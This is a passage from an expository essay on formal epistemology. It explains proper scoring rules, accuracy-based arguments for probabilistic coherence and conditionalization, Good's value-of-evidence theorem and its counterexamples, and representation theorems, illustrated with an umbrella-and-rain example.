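- If the proposition is false, g₀(x) = ∫ t m(t) dt, for t from 0 to x

Schervish proved that these losses always form a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere. With minor exceptions, every proper scoring rule also comes from some set of weights.

The rule is proper, meaning that an agent with credence p minimizes her expected loss by acting on p. If she acts on a credence y instead, her expected loss changes at the rate (y − p) × m(y) as y increases, which is negative when y is below p and positive when y is above it. Acting on y changes her choices only at thresholds between y and p, and she expects each of those changes to make her worse off.

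If she gives every threshold a weight of 1, the losses are (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, which is half the squared error, or Brier score. The extra loss she expects from acting on y is then (y − p)²/2. If every decision has stakes of 10, as the umbrella does, and her credence in rain is 0.5, she expects to lose an extra 0.8 by acting on 0.9, but only 0.0125 by acting on 0.45. Halving an error divides the extra loss by four, so an agent that could improve its own credences would gain much more by removing large errors than by removing the last small ones.

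Her goals affect only the thresholds and the stakes, so the result applies to agents with very different aims. Accuracy is useful to her in fact as well as according to her own credences. If it rains, a higher credence in rain never leads her to a worse choice than a lower one would in decisions of this kind.

### Different decisions, different measures

The weights needn't be uniform. If m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), thresholds near 0 and 1 count most, and the loss for a credence x is −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false, which is the logarithmic score. Levinstein thinks this score roughly suits his credence that his house will burn down in the next year, because credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 would lead him to buy very different amounts of insurance. The fit isn't perfect, since he would act the same with a credence of one in a million as with one in ten million. Whether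 to cancel a picnic usually depends on whether rain is more likely than not, so for rain he prefers a rule that gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5.

The choice of accuracy measure can change which forecaster counts as more accurate. In an example of Levinstein's, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team won, and would adopt whatever credence Bob or Carol reported. She expects Bob to report either 0.25 or 0.75. She thinks there is a 20% chance that Carol knows the result, and that otherwise Carol will report 0.5. By squared error, Alice expects Bob to be more accurate, with a score of 0.1875 to Carol's 0.2 (lower is better). By the logarithmic score, she expects Carol to be slightly more accurate, with about 0.55 to Bob's 0.56. Bob's report can't change any decision with a threshold above 0.75 or below 0.25, whereas Carol's can if she knows the result.

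All strictly proper scoring rules agree on some comparisons. If Alice trusts two forecasters equally, she should expect one who will report 0.2 or 0.8 to be more accurate than one who will report 0.4 or 0.6. But in general, how useful a set of beliefs is depends on the decisions ahead, even among agents who all want to be accurate.

### Does accuracy require coherence?

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. Take the woman from the betting argument, with her credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and compare her with someone whose credences are 0.5 and 0.5:

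| Credences in rain and no rain | Total squared error if it rains | Total squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

A diagram with one credence on each axis shows why the incoherent pair is dominated. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those two points. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings her closer to both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the move reduces her squared distance from each end by 0.02, the square of the distance she moved.

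The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem. If a measure of inaccuracy is continuous and strictly proper, then for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible state, and no coherent set is dominated. The theorem doesn't extend to absolute error, which gives both pairs in the table a score of 1.

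Joyce intended his argument to be purely epistemic, but Schervish's theorem suggests a practical version. Suppose someone offers the woman two tickets, one that pays $2 if it rains and one that pays $2 if it doesn't, each at a price picked at random between $0 and $2. She buys a ticket if its price is less than $2 times her credence that it will pay. Her average loss in dollars, compared with choosing in full knowledge of the weather, equals her total squared error. Whether or not it rains, she loses $0.52 on average with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and would lose $0.50 with credences of 0.5 in each.

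Levinstein assumes from the start that practically rational agents have coherent credences, because otherwise they would be open to Dutch books. The proof that his measures are proper also relies on coherence, since it weights the two outcomes by p and 1 − p. His result explains why a coherent agent should value accuracy, but it doesn't by itself derive the probability axioms from usefulness.

The ticket version also needs a premise about how an incoherent agent chooses. Taking an umbrella is a bet on rain, and leaving it at home is a bet on a dry day. If the threshold for taking it is 0.45, the woman's credence of 0.6 in rain favors taking it, but her credence of 0.6 in a dry day is above 0.55 and favors leaving it. She might instead weigh both outcomes by her own credences, as she did when she turned down the bookmaker's ticket at $0.60. She would then take the umbrella only when the threshold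 is below 0.5, as she would with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so her incoherence does no harm in these decisions. The practical version therefore depends on a link between credences and choices that is as disputable as the one in the betting argument.

Even as an epistemic argument, dominance may lead to the wrong correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson in which someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates hers by squared error has a credence in heads other than 0.7, so each conflicts with her evidence. The pair she ought to adopt, 0.7 and 0.3, does not dominate hers because its squared error is higher if the coin lands tails (0.98 versus 0.65). Its expected error, calculated from the known chances, is lower (0.42 versus 0.51). That is a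 good reason to switch, but it relies on a known probability as well as on dominance.

Different proper rules may also recommend different corrections to an incoherent agent. If she has not settled on a rule, she could reject each correction because it might make her score worse by another rule. Levinstein's account avoids this problem because the decisions an agent expects to face determine which rule is hers. But he has since pointed out, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a proposition's importance may depend on how the world turns out. For example, someone's well-being matters far more to you in worlds where you meet them and fall in love than in worlds where you never meet. If the weights given to propositions vary in this way, the total score is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails.

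### Why should a measure of accuracy be proper?

Teachers all want exam marks to reward accuracy, but some deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue from this analogy that valuing accuracy doesn't commit anyone to strictly proper scoring rules. They consider raising the error to the power of 3/2 or 3 instead of squaring it. Both rules reward getting closer to the truth, but if the chance of rain is 0.7, the credence with the lowest expected penalty is about 0.84 under the first rule and 0.60 under the second. They suggest that a stockbroker might reasonably use the first and a doctor the second.

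Joyce replies that an agent who expects some other credence to be more accurate than her own has a reason to abandon her own, which makes her credence unstable. He argues that since some evidence would make a credence of exactly 0.7 rational, an accuracy measure that gives her a reason to move away from 0.7 must be wrong. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that this defence relies on valuing coherence or self-trust in addition to accuracy. Levinstein can avoid the dispute because, in his version, an agent who moved away from 0.7 would expect to make worse decisions.

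In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss uses Joyce's reasoning against him. He imagines a thinker who regards some incoherent credences as rational and already has a way of avoiding Dutch books. She gives impossible propositions a credence of 0 and certain ones 1, and is never more confident of a proposition than of one that follows from it. To value a gamble with no negative payoffs, she integrates her credence that it will pay more than y over all y from zero up. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in each of the two $1 weather tickets paying. She values each ticket at $0.60, but she is certain that the pair will pay exactly $1, so she values the pair at $1 and won't buy both for $1.20.

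Suppose that someone with rational credences shouldn't prefer to replace them without new evidence. A person who considers her own incoherent credences rational will apply this principle to them as well as to coherent ones. But Joyce's theorem implies that some coherent alternative is more accurate than her credences in every state. Because her way of choosing respects dominance, she must prefer that alternative, given her own credences, which violates the principle. She can resolve the conflict by rejecting strict propriety or another premise of the theorem, concluding that no scoring rule is adequate, or denying that all coherent credences are rational. Pruss concludes that the argument shouldn't greatly trouble someone with her commitments, but accepts that it may still have considerable force for someone undecided about whether any incoherent credences are rational.

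Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning*, question whether purely epistemic value can be a number at all. They give an example of three people's credences in three true propositions:

| | First proposition | Second proposition | Third proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bill | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carole | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Bill is closer to the truth than Alison on two of the three propositions, Carole is closer than Bill on two, and Alison is closer than Carole on two, so counting propositions ranks them in a circle. Adding up their errors removes the circle, but it requires a view about how much accuracy on one proposition makes up for inaccuracy on another. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think that no purely epistemic consideration can justify such a view. They make a similar complaint about propriety, which compares expected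 scores and so needs numbers, not just a ranking. Decision theorists justify such numbers by appealing to an agent's preferences, which Joyce wanted to avoid.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler grant that a pragmatist can use preferences to settle how important each proposition is. Levinstein does this by making his weights depend on the stakes of the agent's decisions. However, he also assumes that she already has numerical utilities. His account therefore has the same problem as bets in utility, because a theorem like Savage's would already have provided coherent credences.

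### Comforting falsehoods and pointless truths

Levinstein assumes that the agent's actions and credences don't affect whether the proposition is true, and that the agent places no value on having the belief itself. Without these assumptions, the most useful credence may not be the one the agent's evidence supports.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia has a mind reader who controls whether a proposition is true. He will make it true if your credences are exactly 0.8 in the proposition and 0.1 in its negation. If you have any other credences, he will make it false if your credence in it is above 0.5, and true otherwise. The incoherent pair then has a total squared error of 0.05, while every other pair has an error of at least 0.25.

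Daoust and Côté-Bouchard give a more ordinary case. Alice is very ill and unlikely to survive, but she would find it comforting to believe she will. Suppose her evidence supports a credence of 0.2, her other decisions give equal weight to every threshold, and a credence of y gives her comfort worth 0.3y. Her expected loss from worse decisions, minus the comfort, is (y − 0.2)²/2 − 0.3y. This is lowest at y = 0.5, so the practical value of her credence is no longer a proper score, because she would be better off with a credence of 0.5 than with the one her evidence supports, if she could adopt it.

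Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also object that some truths have no practical value. Someone with ten seconds to live has no use for knowing whether Muir Woods contains an even number of giant sequoias. Levinstein can reply that the measure stays strictly proper as long as the agent leaves open the possibility, however remote, of facing a decision at any threshold. They answer that the dying person can be certain no such decision will come, at least if rational people can be certain of anything.

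If she is certain, all the weights are zero and every credence scores zero. That score is still proper, though not strictly, so the case doesn't give her a reason to prefer an improper measure. It also gives her no practical reason to prefer one credence about the sequoias to another.

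## Why a goal-directed agent would seek evidence and update by Bayes' rule

If accurate credences lead to better decisions, an agent has a reason to look for evidence before she acts. She also needs a rule for responding to it, because responding badly can leave her worse off than if she had never looked. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who will conditionalize and then maximize expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before acting.

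### A free forecast

Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 for the woman, getting wet has a utility of −5, and staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 0. Her credence in rain is 0.3. The expected utility of carrying the umbrella is −1 and that of leaving it is 0.3 × −5 = −1.5, so she carries it.

Now she can read a free forecast that is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. Out of 100 days, she expects 30 to be rainy, with rain forecast on 24 of them, and 70 to be dry, with rain forecast on 14 of them.

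| Forecast | Probability | Credence in rain afterwards | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.38 | 24/38 ≈ 0.63 | −1 | −3.16 |
| Dry | 0.62 | 6/62 ≈ 0.10 | −1 | −0.48 |

She will take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain and leave it otherwise. Her expected payoff before reading the forecast is therefore 0.38 × −1 + 0.62 × −0.48, or about −0.68. The forecast is worth 0.32 to her, which is the most she should pay for it.

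A forecast that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because she would take the umbrella either way. She takes it whenever her credence in rain is above 0.2, and even a forecast of a dry day would leave her credence at 0.22. Additional evidence can also be worth much less than the first piece. A second forecast, as reliable as the first and with independent errors, would raise her expected result only from −0.68 to −0.60. If the time or money needed to get it would lower her result by 0.1, she should skip it.

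Good's proof is short. Let a* be the best option without looking, and for each possible piece of evidence E let a_E be the best option once she has learned E. By definition, a_E is at least as good as a* given E. Weighting by her credence in each E and adding up gives

Σ Cr(E) × EU(a_E | E) ≥ Σ Cr(E) × EU(a* | E) = EU(a*)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal if a* would still be among the best options whatever she learned; otherwise, looking first is strictly better.

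Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax regimes for the American states. If the government cares only about total income, picking the best regime for each state will produce at least as much as imposing one regime on all of them.

Others had reached the idea before Good. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Savage (1954) as well as Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

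The gain is only expected, and only according to the agent's own credences. On about six days in a hundred, the woman will leave her umbrella at home because of the forecast and get soaked. She may also be wrong about how accurate the forecaster is. If it rains on 30% of days but the forecast is right only 60% of the time, her average loss from following it will be 1.06 a day, slightly more than if she always carried the umbrella.

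### Choosing how to update

Good assumed conditionalization. Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, gave a closely related argument for it, which *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out. An agent knows that she will learn which one of several incompatible propositions is true, and that she will then choose an action using her new credences. She chooses an updating plan in advance, which specifies how each piece of evidence will change her credences. The value of a plan in a given state is the utility of the action it would lead her to take in that state.

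Brown shows that no plan has a higher expected utility than conditionalization, whatever decision the agent later faces. As in Good's proof, the conditionalizer responds to each piece of evidence by choosing the option that is best by the agent's present credences given that evidence. Any other plan leads to an option that is no better, and each such plan does strictly worse in some decisions.

In the forecast example, the comparison depends on the decision. The table adds a case in which the woman is carrying a painting, so getting wet would mean a loss of 50 instead of 5.

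| Plan | Credence in rain after forecasts of rain and dry | Expected result, wetting costs 5 | Expected result, wetting costs 50 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.63 and 0.10 | −0.68 | −1 | 0.143 |
| Treat the forecast as certain | 1 and 0 | −0.68 | −3.38 | 0.200 |
| Move a third as far as conditionalization | 0.41 and 0.23 | −1 | −1 | 0.173 |
| Ignore the forecast | 0.30 and 0.30 | −1 | −1 | 0.210 |

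In the ordinary umbrella decision, treating the forecast as certain does no harm. With the painting, it leads her to leave the umbrella after every dry forecast, even though the chance of rain is still 10% by her original credences. She would do better to avoid the free forecast, because without it she would carry the umbrella and expect −1. An agent therefore has reason to seek evidence only if she expects to respond to it reasonably well.

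The last column of the table illustrates a result from Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006). They measured a plan's value by the accuracy of the credences it produces and proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization alone has the highest expected accuracy. The main condition is that the accuracy measure is strictly proper. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* explains, Brown's proof can assume that the agent will choose the best action according to her later credences, but the accuracy version needs strict propriety to guarantee that her later credences have the highest expected accuracy when judged by those same credences.

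Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew also found an argument that doesn't use the agent's prior to compare plans. It adds the accuracy of the prior to the accuracy of the credences the plan produces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the plan isn't conditionalization, some other combination of prior and plan has a higher total in every state, provided that the accuracy measure is continuous, strictly proper and additive. This shows a fault in the combination but not necessarily in the plan, since the agent could sometimes remove the fault by keeping the plan and changing her prior.

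Conditionalization may not be the best rule for someone who doesn't use it for all their updates. Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated a group of people who each tossed a coin with the same unknown bias. Each person updated on their own tosses, averaged their credences with those of other members, and repeated the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that conditionalizing on their own tosses was less accurate on average than using a rule that Bas van Fraassen devised as a crude model of inference to the best explanation.

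Pettigrew replied that the members should have conditionalized on what they heard from others too, and that the other rule only compensated for the averaging. His reply defends conditionalization as an ideal, but it also means that an agent with several non-Bayesian habits may do worse after correcting just one. This matters for any prediction that agents will become Bayesian through small improvements.

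### The Lewis–Teller bets

David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973. The argument can be applied to the original umbrella example, in which the woman had a credence of 0.32 that she would see dark clouds and a credence of 0.5 in rain given dark clouds. Suppose she plans to raise her credence in rain to 0.6 if she sees them. A bookmaker who knows this can trade with her as follows.

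Before she looks at the sky, she sells him a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if it rains after a dark sky. She refunds the $50 if the sky isn't dark. She also pays him $3.20 for a ticket that pays $10 if the sky is dark. Both prices are fair by her credences. If the sky is dark, he sells her a $100 ticket on rain for $60, which is fair by her new credence.

| | Sky not dark | Dark sky, rain | Dark sky, dry |
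|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket sold for $50 | $0 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Dark-sky ticket bought for $3.20 | −$3.20 | +$6.80 | +$6.80 |
| Rain ticket bought for $60 | no sale | +$40 | −$60 |
| Total | −$3.20 | −$3.20 | −$3.20 |

The bookmaker profits by buying the rain ticket at her earlier price and selling it back at her later one. The small ticket on a dark sky ensures that she also loses money on mornings when no second trade takes place. If she had planned a credence below 0.5, he would have reversed the two trades on rain but still sold her the ticket on a dark sky.

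Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, gives the theorem and its converse, that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from such strategies. He also points out that the standard proofs require a plan to fix a single response to each piece of evidence. He finds this requirement hard to justify when subjective Bayesians allow so many different priors.

In his example, a meteorologist waits to hear where a hurricane has struck. Conditionalizing on the news that it struck Florida would give her a credence of 0.75 in Panama City, but one of the plans he considers lets her adopt either 0.7 or 0.8. If she thinks she is equally likely to adopt either, a bookmaker who buys at 0.75 beforehand can't be sure of selling at a profit afterwards. Her plan is still worse by Brown's comparison, because judged by her prior, both credences are worse guides to action than 0.75,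 unless she thinks her choice between them carries information about the hurricane.

### After the evidence arrives

These results show which plan is best before the evidence arrives. They don't show that the woman would be making a mistake if she planned to have a credence of 0.5 after seeing dark clouds, but found herself at 0.6 when she saw them. The bookmaker has to place his first bets in advance, so he can't be sure of profiting from a change that nobody foresaw. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that people who choose new credences after learning the evidence don't expose themselves to a Dutch book by doing so, however they choose them.

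Pettigrew therefore separates what an agent plans to do, what she is disposed to do and what she actually does. We need a further premise to get from a good plan to a requirement on her later credences. One such premise is that she should carry out a plan that was rational when she made it, as long as she has learned only what the plan allowed for and still wants the same things.

Her new credences don't give her a reason to accept this premise. By a credence of 0.6, a credence of 0.6 is the most accurate one to have. Her old credences, taken as they were, would send her all the way back to 0.2. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed that she should use her old credences but count only the states in which the evidence is true. Rain with dark clouds and a dry day with dark clouds each had a credence of 0.16, so if she measures accuracy by squared error she should choose the credence y that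 minimizes

0.16 × (1 − y)² + 0.16 × y²

This is 0.5, as conditionalization requires. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew 2023) describes how Pettigrew gave up the argument for a time and then returned to it. The argument does apply to the agent after she has learned something. However, in one step she ignores the excluded states and keeps her old weights on the rest, which is already most of conditionalization. Someone who thinks that seeing the clouds entitles her to reweigh the remaining states will reject that step.

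An agent who can commit in advance to her later responses doesn't need the extra premise, because her earlier credences determine which responses she commits to. In some problems, though, those credences favour not updating at all.

### When free evidence looks harmful

Since Good's proof is valid, a case in which free evidence does harm must violate one of his assumptions. One is that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a set in which no two can be true together.

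Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, numbered here from 0 to 59. A woman who glances at the clock can locate the hand only to within one position, so if it is at 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. A bookmaker offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Before looking, her credence in each is 0.5, so she buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 52, two of the three remaining positions are odd, so she buys the bet on odd and loses because 52 is even. If the hand is at 53, she buys the bet on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, glancing and then conditionalizing costs her 60 cents, and she can work this out before she looks.

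But "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" can both be true. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the betting argument for conditionalization also assumes that no two possible pieces of evidence can both be true.

Defenders of Good's theorem can say that the case misdescribes her evidence. If she knows how the clock works and knows that her evidence is "51, 52 or 53", she can infer that the hand is at 52, because no other position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow answer that she may be unable to tell exactly what her evidence is, because that would be as hard as reading the clock exactly.

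Another reply is that a glance should leave her most confident in the middle position. With credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, she would buy the winning bet. But if her credence in each neighbouring position is above 0.25, the bookmaker can still find a price at which looking makes her lose. Miriam Schoenfield has shown that the most accurate plan in such cases is to conditionalize on having received the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gallow worries that someone who can't tell which evidence she has can't carry out that plan.

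Inexact evidence doesn't always cause this problem. Graves extended Good's theorem to cases in which an observation shifts an agent's credences without making her certain of anything. Ahmed and Salow argue that this extension still excludes observations like the glance at the clock. They defend a weaker principle, that an agent should accept any free chance to make her action depend on the true answer to a question. For example, she should use a machine that reads the clock exactly and places the right bet for her, even if she never learns where the hand is.

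#### Caution about risk

Good also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule that lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes. The rule starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p².

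With the original cost of 5 for getting wet, such an agent carries her umbrella if she has no forecast, which is worth −1 for certain. If she follows the forecast, she has a 0.06 chance of −5, a 0.38 chance of −1 and a 0.56 chance of 0. By Buchak's rule this is worth

−5 + 0.94² × 4 + 0.56² × 1 ≈ −1.15

so she would rather carry the umbrella whatever the forecast. But if she reads a forecast of a dry day, leaving the umbrella is then worth −5 + 0.903² × 5 ≈ −0.92, and she will leave it. She therefore prefers not to read the free forecast and would even pay up to 0.15 to avoid it.

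Good's proof adds up what the agent gains after each possible piece of evidence, but a cautious agent cares about how good and bad results are spread across those possibilities. Similarly, a government that cares about equality may reject a plan that gives each state its own best tax regime, because the plan could increase inequality between states.

Defenders of expected utility take the payment as a sign that Buchak's rule is irrational. Ahmed and Salow list several replies. One is that, as with the betting argument, traders who would exploit an agent following the rule are rare and avoidable. Another is that the agent isn't giving up a better option. If she knew that reading the forecast would change her mind, she never had the option of reading it and carrying the umbrella anyway. If she could commit to carrying the umbrella, reading the forecast would do no harm.

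Buchak has suggested that refusing free evidence seems odd because it is epistemically irrational, even when it makes practical sense. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow dispute this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they showed that cautious agents must sometimes avoid free evidence for accuracy's sake too. They also found that conditionalization is no longer the best plan if an agent applies Buchak's rule to accuracy when choosing one. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's argument about updating after the evidence arrives still supports conditionalization.

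#### A range of credences

Good raised a worry about agents with imprecise credences, which he credited to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose that a red or black card lies face down, and the woman has so little idea of its colour that her credence in red covers the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone has also tossed a fair coin, and she can pay 0.4 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed heads, which gives her an expected gain of 0.1.

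Before deciding, she can ask for free whether the coin and card "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the coin landed heads only if the card is red, so her credence in heads then ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't match, it landed heads only if the card is black, which gives the same range. If she judges options by their lowest expected value across the range, the ticket is then worth −0.3 to her, so she refuses it. Either answer would lead her to give up a bet that she thought was good before asking.

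The assumption of a single credence function fails here. Good's theorem still holds for every precise credence in the range. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in red, for example, would buy the ticket after a match, refuse it otherwise, and expect to gain 0.25. The cautious rule uses a credence of 0.1 in red after a match and 0.9 after a mismatch, a combination that no single prior supports.

An orthodox Bayesian will see this as a reason to have precise credences. Defenders of imprecise credences can change the decision rule instead, and Ahmed and Salow note that some rules may preserve a weaker form of the theorem.

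#### Being seen to look

Evidence can also harm an agent when other people react to the agent having it. Suppose the woman has to buy her umbrella from a stallholder who normally charges 1 but charges 3 to anyone he has seen reading the forecast, because he knows they want an umbrella only when rain is likely. After a forecast of rain she will still buy one, since leaving without it is worth −3.16. Reading the forecast gives her an expected result of 0.38 × −3 + 0.62 × −0.48, or about −1.44, compared with −1 if she doesn't read it.

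Good's theorem requires that looking doesn't change the payoffs of her options, but here it does. A defender can fairly say that the forecast was never free. If she could read it in secret, she would expect −0.68, as before. In competition, then, the theorem gives an agent a reason to gather evidence only when the gain from knowing more outweighs the loss from rivals' reactions.

Someone can react to an agent's looking before it happens, by predicting it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a reliable predictor who has filled one of two boxes and left the other empty. If she predicted that you would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box. You think each prediction equally likely, so without looking you would choose the white box and expect $1. If you look, then whatever the weather, you will become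 confident that she predicted you would, and you will choose the black box. But looking can't change what is already in the boxes, so by your present credences you expect only $0.50 from that choice.

Schwarz also gives a case without a rival or predictor, in which a reader looks up the villain of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it. Knowing who the villain is spoils the suspense. One commenter on his post replied that reading the novel with that knowledge should count as a different act from reading it without, so looking changes her options. According to Schwarz, the problem arises because anyone who looks learns both the answer and that she has looked. This makes no difference in the ordinary umbrella case, because neither the weather nor how unpleasant it is to get wet depends on whether she has read the forecast.

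## Whether acting like a Bayesian means having probabilities

Good and Brown began with an agent who already has credences, whereas representation theorems begin with her choices. A typical theorem shows that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there are a probability function and a utility function that rank her options by expected utility exactly as she ranks them. If having such preferences is useful, the theorems may seem to show that having coherent credences is useful too, but whether they do depends on how much an agent's choices reveal about her beliefs.

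### From preferences to numbers

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the simplest theorem of this kind in 1947. It concerns lotteries whose chances the agent knows, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
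- *Continuity.* If she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- *Independence.* If she prefers L to M, she also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M when the rest of the lottery is the same.

An agent who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Continuity makes it possible to measure utilities by comparing outcomes with lotteries. In the original umbrella example, where utilities ran from 0 to 10, being dry but encumbered has a utility of 7 if the woman is indifferent between that and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

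This theorem takes the chances as given, so it doesn't derive any credences. Savage's theorem derives credences and utilities together. His agent chooses among acts, each of which leads to some outcome in each state of the world, and nobody tells her how likely the states are. Besides completeness and transitivity, these axioms do most of the work:

- *The sure-thing principle.* If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between the acts doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is.
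- *State independence.* Her preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which she gets them.
- *Prize independence.* If she would rather win a prize on one event than on another, the same is true of any other prize she wants.
- *Divisibility.* If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one piece wouldn't reverse her preference.

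As *Context-dependent Utilities* notes, Savage also assumed that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If she were, we couldn't infer anything about her beliefs from her choices.

Savage inferred comparative beliefs from bets. If the woman would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if the horse called Ash wins, she counts as thinking rain is more likely than Ash winning. The sure-thing principle makes these comparisons behave like probabilities. Suppose C is incompatible with both A and B. A prize on "A or C" and the same prize on "B or C" both pay if C is true, so her preference between them must match her preference between a prize on A and the same prize on B.

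Divisibility turns the comparisons into numbers. Suppose someone will toss a coin ten times, and the woman doesn't care which of the 1,024 possible sequences a prize depends on. If she would rather stake the prize on rain than on 204 of the sequences, but would rather stake it on 205 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or about 0.2. More tosses would narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, we can treat acts as lotteries with known chances and derive the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

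Many people violate the sure-thing principle. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous test, which can be presented as a draw from 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People often prefer A to B but D to C. The two choices differ only on tickets 12–100, where both options in each choice have the same outcome. An agent who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² will choose this way if $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to her, so an argument from usefulness would first have to show that she should accept his axiom.

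### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Even when an agent's choices satisfy the axioms, we don't have to describe her with probabilities. Zynda showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. He used a scale from 1 to 10, on which a probability p becomes 9p + 1. The woman's credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in a dry day become 2.8 and 8.2, which add up to 11, although certainty is 10 on this scale.

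If she used these numbers as weights in the usual formula, she would sometimes choose differently, but the decision rule can change too. Suppose she subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before using it as a weight. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 7.2 × 10 = 72, and taking it is worth 1.8 × 7 + 7.2 × 7 = 63. These are nine times the original values of 8 and 7. Every other option's value is also multiplied by nine, so she makes all the same choices.

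Zynda's scale seems to be only a change of notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, since equal differences in probability remain equal. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) gives an example that is harder to dismiss as notation, in which p becomes 1/(1 − p) − 2 and certainty becomes infinite. A credence of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.2 becomes −0.75. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 is now a step of 0.5, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 is a step of 5. With a suitable decision rule, an agent with these credences also chooses exactly as the Bayesian does.

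Zynda's own response is to treat as real only what all these descriptions have in common. The woman can then think a dry day more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Coherence requires her to follow comparative rules that de Finetti proposed, instead of the usual axioms. For example, adding the same alternative to two propositions, when it is incompatible with both, must not change which one she considers more likely.

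Meacham and Weisberg object that Zynda's view discards too much by keeping only a ranking of confidence. People decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would have to think harder if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the difference in confidence helps explain why, and a ranking omits it. Zynda's view also makes it meaningless to say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

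*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that anyone who believes credences are real needs an account of when two descriptions differ only in notation. On one natural account, differences in confidence are real, but the zero point and the unit are conventions. Zynda's scale then describes the same beliefs as the probabilities do, while Meacham and Weisberg's describes different ones. But this account needs evidence other than choices, such as how long people hesitate, because the choices are the same under all of these descriptions.

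#### When money is worth less in the rain

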